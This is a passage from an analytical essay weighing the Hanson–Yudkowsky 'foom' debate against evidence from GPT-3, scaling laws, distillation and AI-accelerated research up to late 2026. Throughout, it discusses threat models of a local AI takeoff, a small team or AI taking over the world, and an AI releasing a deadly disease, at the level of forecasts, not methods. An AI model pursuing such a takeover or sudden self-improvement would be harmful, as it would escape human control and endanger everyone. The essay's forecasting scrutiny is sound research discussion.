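Christiano tested this in 2022 on the kind of letter puzzle that Mitchell's program Copycat had tried to solve. A typical puzzle shows how one string of letters changes and asks for the matching change to another string. An OpenAI language model solved nine of the ten he gave it. Ten puzzles don't cover all of analogical reasoning, but a field that had supposedly gone 5% of the way in two decades should not have produced such a result so soon. The failed projection weakens Hanson's forecasting method more than his case against foom, because AI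 can arrive early and still spread through the whole economy.

### Does deep learning belong on the Eliezer–Robin axis?

Yudkowsky pictures a single axis running from Hanson's view through his own and beyond. One LessWrong commenter called this "quite misleading" and thought the success of deep learning was mostly orthogonal to that axis and contradicted both men in different ways.

GPT-3 has no single position on the axis between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Its simple design and broad abilities put it beyond Yudkowsky, as he said. But it learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), nearly all of them from human writing. Someone beyond Yudkowsky on the axis should have expected AI to need even less inherited knowledge than he expected, so on that question GPT-3 lies back towards Hanson.

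The objection defeats the image, but it doesn't show that GPT-3 favoured neither man's view. As with AlphaGo Zero, the event counts against whichever of the two views made it less likely. If, to use invented numbers, GPT-3 had a 1 in 100 chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 1 in 1,000 chance on Hanson's, it would favour Yudkowsky by ten to one, although neither man could claim to have predicted it. The milder claim that Yudkowsky "came off better" can survive the objection, but the claim about the "further Eliezer side" needs to be tied to a specific question.

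### Hanson's later responses

Hanson did not accept that the new systems had made foom more worrying. In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) argued that people have usually waited for concrete examples of powerful things before working out how to control them. In the year 1000, he wrote, nobody could have thought usefully about controlling cars or international courts. In *AI risk, again*, Hanson (2023) wrote that ChatGPT and similar models had "spooked a great many" people, who now called it irresponsible to release them.

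He argued more directly the following month, in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), that three things are each quite rare: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the first two looked closely correlated, since an AI able to improve itself would probably also advance quickly. If so, the chance of all three occurring together is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

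Language models are a technology that broadly improves abilities, so one of Hanson's rare events has arguably happened. But the technology has been hard to keep secret. OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, and several other companies built comparable models within about two years.

According to a LessWrong summary of his views, Hanson thought talk about deep learning was overblown, but he would pay more attention if an AI got better at useful tasks by talking to itself. Reasoning models such as o1 do this by writing out intermediate steps, noticing some of their mistakes and trying other approaches before giving an answer. If the summary is accurate, Hanson now has the evidence he asked for.

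Liron Shapira, who worries about extinction from AI, debated Hanson in 2024. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, he said he had wanted to produce the authoritative follow-up to the 2008 debate. He thought Yudkowsky had given up on debating Hanson again.

Yudkowsky has also kept to the older story. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *More Was Possible*, a review in Asterisk, noted that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell an account mostly from 2005 to 2008, in which foom warps an AI's values beyond recognition.

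## What do Yudkowsky and his allies concede, and what do critics add?

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that the debate had gone his way, but in the same conversations he conceded that he had been wrong about how AI would gain ability quickly. He had told Hanson that an AI would do so by improving itself. Instead, AI gained ability quickly because people gave it more compute, and no system had to redesign itself.

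### Fast gains without self-improvement

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said he could now imagine developers scaling a system to "interesting human+ levels" without recursive self-improvement or the other "old tricks" he had relied on. He thought fast gains could come well before a foom. He therefore found it more plausible that AI might stay for a while at useful levels below superintelligence, though he wasn't sure this would help anyone.

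He still said that an AI well past human intelligence in every respect would tend to foom, and he suspected that he would too if he could back up, copy and edit his own mind. One participant answered that such an AI might find only marginal improvements, because current learning algorithms could already be close to the best possible. That guess now looks wrong, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year.

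Ngo wrote that he expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and much scientific research while still well short of AGI, and that Yudkowsky seemed to disagree. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world ended, but he was less willing to accept that an AI might design nanomachinery by then. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This doesn't count against him, but he deserves little credit for it, since he had only said that his view allowed it.

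In a later discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky called GPT-3 "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint". Dario Amodei had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, and Yudkowsky credited him with something like an advance prediction. But Yudkowsky doubted that the same design, made about 1,700 times larger, would match a human. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky himself had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any such predictions, and said his model of the future mostly didn't let him make them. This makes it hard to credit him with foreseeing the path of deep learning.

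Yudkowsky made a smaller concession about speed. He had long argued that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein was tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI would cross it quickly. He now thought the gap was a little wider, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the best human players. In 2017 he had cited roughly the same two years as a sign that something like foom was possible.

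Some of Yudkowsky's defenders concede more. One LessWrong reader, who thought Yudkowsky came off better in the debate, still counted his dismissal of large, simple neural networks among "a few major mistakes".

### The Law of Earlier Failure

Later that September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why Yudkowsky had missed the power of scaling. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily in his early writing on one powerful abstraction, self-improvement, and had paid too little attention to how messy it would be in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake but disagreed with Ngo about what it was.

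Yudkowsky explained it with what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, the idea that people imagine failing at the interesting part of a problem but usually fail sooner, at some dull step. The founders of a company may worry about serving a million users and then go under because they can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Yudkowsky thought he had made a closely related error. He had looked for the strongest argument against Hanson's objections and settled on self-improvement, but missed that the objections could fail earlier, in "a more boring way", when someone used 10,000 of Google's TPU chips on a problem and made progress.

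He also blamed his reaction to the audience, which had nodded along to Hanson. He had focused on how Hanson might be right and how to persuade the listeners, and had neglected the ways reality might be more extreme than his own view.

This is a real admission, but it gives Hanson too little credit. Hanson had said that most AI successes come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously. Using 10,000 chips on a problem is close to what he described. The result refutes his expectation of slow progress, but not his argument that one small project is unlikely to outgrow everyone else, because few projects can afford 10,000 chips.

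Ngo then based an objection on this mistake. Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI will be "consequentialist", choosing its actions for their effects on the world, and that this will probably lead to human extinction. Ngo said this argument also has to assume that nothing unforeseen will make it much less relevant first. Knowing that a surprising revolution in AI was coming would make that assumption harder to believe, even if nobody knew what the revolution would be. Anyone who had learned in 2008 that one was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AGI.

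Yudkowsky answered that he already allowed for surprises when he told people to prepare for an unknown "miracle", and he asked why anyone should expect the surprise in that particular place. This is a good reply to someone counting on a specific rescue, but a weaker one to Ngo, who was asking only for less confidence. Still, less confidence in self-improvement doesn't imply slower progress, and the revolution that came made progress faster.

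### Had he thought self-improvement was necessary?

Yudkowsky gave two accounts of his old position that month. In the early September chat he said he had thought self-improvement or similar tricks "would be necessary". He told Ngo that he had always meant self-improvement as a way for AI to go much further once it had got far enough, "not the way AI would scale to human-level generality". He complained that Ngo had mistaken the point other people got stuck on for the centre of his view.

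The book gives the second account some support, since Yudkowsky expected the real foom only once an AI could do AI theory (p. 268).

But "always" is too strong. He had also written that it would count against him "to some degree" if programmers with only partial insight brought a mind smoothly to average human ability (pp. 274–275). Developers with limited understanding of how language models work inside have since done something very like this, at least for work that people do in writing, so by his own standard the result counts somewhat against him.

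The accounts can be partly reconciled. In the first he was discussing "human+" levels, and the book does say that smooth progress should not continue past a very smart human without an intelligence explosion (p. 275), which is the forecast he weakened in 2021.

### 1a3orn's scorecard

1a3orn tried to score Hanson's and Yudkowsky's predictions. To limit cherry-picking, 1a3orn used only predictions from the debate book on which strong evidence had arrived by 2023. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by what happened.

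1a3orn judged that Yudkowsky won on Cyc and, by a little, on AI arriving before brain emulation. Hanson won on the importance of compute, on sharing learned content between systems, and on sharing improvements to their design. The questions about human knowledge and simple designs were too unclear to call. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", although a reader who gave Cyc a lot of weight might call it a draw. The margin is thin because two of Hanson's three wins concern sharing and could reasonably count as one.

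Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, was harsher in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which argues against giving Yudkowsky's views on AI risk extra weight. But he called his own examples cherry-picked and thought there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something.

His main complaint about the debate was that Yudkowsky had offered weak support for an extreme forecast. By Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, once an AI had nanotechnology (p. 400). Garfinkel found four main reasons in the book for expecting a small team to set off such a jump:

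- a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte;
- the brain doesn't look all that complicated;
- humans far outperform chimpanzees;
- natural selection, a simple process, produced the human mind.

These are reasons to think that a powerful mind could have a fairly simple design, but they don't give much reason to expect that a small team would find the design first or that it would need little compute.

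Garfinkel thought Hanson's emphasis on compute and content fitted deep learning better, though he did not think Hanson had foreseen it. One defender of Yudkowsky, who still thought his forecast roughly correct, answered that it made no sense to criticise Yudkowsky for not admitting an error he didn't believe he had made.

### Compute and algorithms

1a3orn's best evidence on compute is the history of deep learning. People usually date the boom to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its makers ran it on graphics processors, which let them train a much bigger network in about a week. Over the next eight years, the compute in leading training runs doubled about every six months.

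GPT-3, for example, was far from a basement project. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A desktop processor from 2008, at perhaps 10¹¹ operations a second, would have needed about 100,000 years.

Yudkowsky's guess about a 2008 desktop was about running a finished mind, which takes far less compute than training one. By 2023 people could run a language model on a laptop, so one reader gave him a little credit. 1a3orn replied that the laptop models were much weaker than the best ones and could not go on learning. GPT-3 would not have fit in a 2008 desktop's memory, because its 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and a desktop then had a few gigabytes.

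Yudkowsky also argues that researchers use so much compute because of their own "cognitive limitations", and that better researchers would need less. A LessWrong reader made the related argument that researchers in 2008 with modern chips would still have had to invent the methods to use them, but with modern papers they might have got a long way on the hardware they had. Nobody can run that experiment, but the amount of compute researchers used doesn't by itself show how much they needed.

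Later evidence favors Yudkowsky more than 1a3orn did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

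That limit is still about 300 times what GPT-3 used, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, so a small team would be short of compute even if its final training run needed little. The importance of algorithms also doesn't show that progress came from a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky expected, because many small improvements can add up to the same gain.

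### Sharing and retraining

1a3orn thought Hanson was clearly right that AI systems would come to share what they learn. Engineers routinely take a network trained for one purpose and adapt it to another. They can sometimes merge two versions of an image generator by averaging the numbers inside them. Most of the field now also uses the transformer, so improving it helps with speech, text and images at once.

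Several readers were surprised by this verdict and pointed out that developers mostly retrain their models from scratch, discarding what the old ones learned. One thought that exchanging knowledge directly between two language models was "approximately impossible" at the time. Others listed ways to do it, but averaging the models' weights works only when the two models share a starting point and early training, which models from rival companies usually don't.

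Both sides are partly right, because Yudkowsky made two claims. He said that separately trained AIs would hold their thoughts in different languages, which is still largely true of the internal workings of language models. He also said that design improvements would be hard to pass between projects. He was wrong about this, since the transformer spread from a single published paper to almost the whole industry.

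Another route, which he didn't consider, is distillation, in which one company trains its model on text written by another company's model. Both models use human language, so they don't need a common internal language. Hobbyists were already copying abilities from GPT-4 into smaller models this way in 2023. Distillation is slower and lossier than copying a file, but it lets followers catch up without reinventing everything, as Hanson's argument requires.

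### The team in the basement

In a comment on Jotto999's post, Christiano wrote that AI projects had become billion-dollar affairs and that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than it had in 2008. He said people were now mostly asking whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion, which he considered a different question.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and isn't on MIRI's staff, defended Yudkowsky. He remembered OpenAI as having about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and he thought a well-chosen group of nine could have done most of the work. Christiano thought each model's team probably had fewer than ten people, depending on how one counts those who built the infrastructure, but that projects were getting larger. Ten months later, Zack M. Davis counted about 290 names on OpenAI's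 list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as counterevidence and said he had become less confident in small teams, though he still expected many small teams to be less than a year behind the leaders.

Habryka also objected to measuring the danger by a company's size. A country that starts a nuclear war can destroy civilisation without first becoming rich, and an AI that released a deadly disease could do the same. This is a good argument about risk, but it moves away from the 2008 debate, in which Yudkowsky predicted a jump in ability as well as a disaster.

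Some of Yudkowsky's sympathisers still think a small project could produce a sudden jump in AI capability. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends a version of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects the jump to come from a new kind of AI that needs much less compute than language models do. If he is right, the size of today's projects is weak evidence about the size of the project that will make the jump.

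### Scoring GPT-3 on six questions

The disagreements become easier to follow if GPT-3 is scored on each question separately.

| Question | GPT-3 | Whose view it fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Mostly one large transformer | Yudkowsky's, though it was simpler than he expected |
| Generality | Many text tasks without separate training for each | Yudkowsky's |
| Compute | About 3 × 10²³ operations | Hanson's |
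| Human text | About 300 billion tokens | Hanson's on needing it, Yudkowsky's on learning it from raw data |
| Size of project | 31 authors, using a computing cluster from Microsoft | Mixed: few people, a lot of capital |
| Self-improvement | None | Neither: it shows fast gains without it, but doesn't test what happens after it starts |

Yudkowsky's single axis works only for the first two rows. To place GPT-3 at one point on it, someone would have to decide how much each row matters, and he and Hanson never agreed on that.

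The rows also differ in how relevant they are to foom. A simple design makes a local takeoff more likely only if a single project can find it and keep it to itself. Compute and project size bear more directly on the chance of a local takeoff, and GPT-3 supports Yudkowsky's case least on those two rows.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The last row has changed most since 2020. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

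This is the closest so far to the feedback Yudkowsky described in 2008, when he compared self-improvement to reinvested interest. But people still run the company and choose its goals, and a doubling is far less than a foom that takes weeks. A single estimate also can't show whether the rate will keep rising or settle at the new level. Anthropic expects more. In a securities filing that November, it said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

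So far the speed-up has not visibly put one company far ahead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis called Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "the new #1" in late October 2026. In November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and an OpenAI model second. If the leading companies all have AI systems that help with research, they can speed up together, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

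But public rankings could miss a private lead. OpenAI used an unreleased model to write the 722 mathematics manuscripts it posted that October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the evidence could speed up other developers. The company evidently believes that rivals could use its methods if they knew them, as Hanson would expect. It is also trying to keep the gains to itself, which a local takeoff would require.
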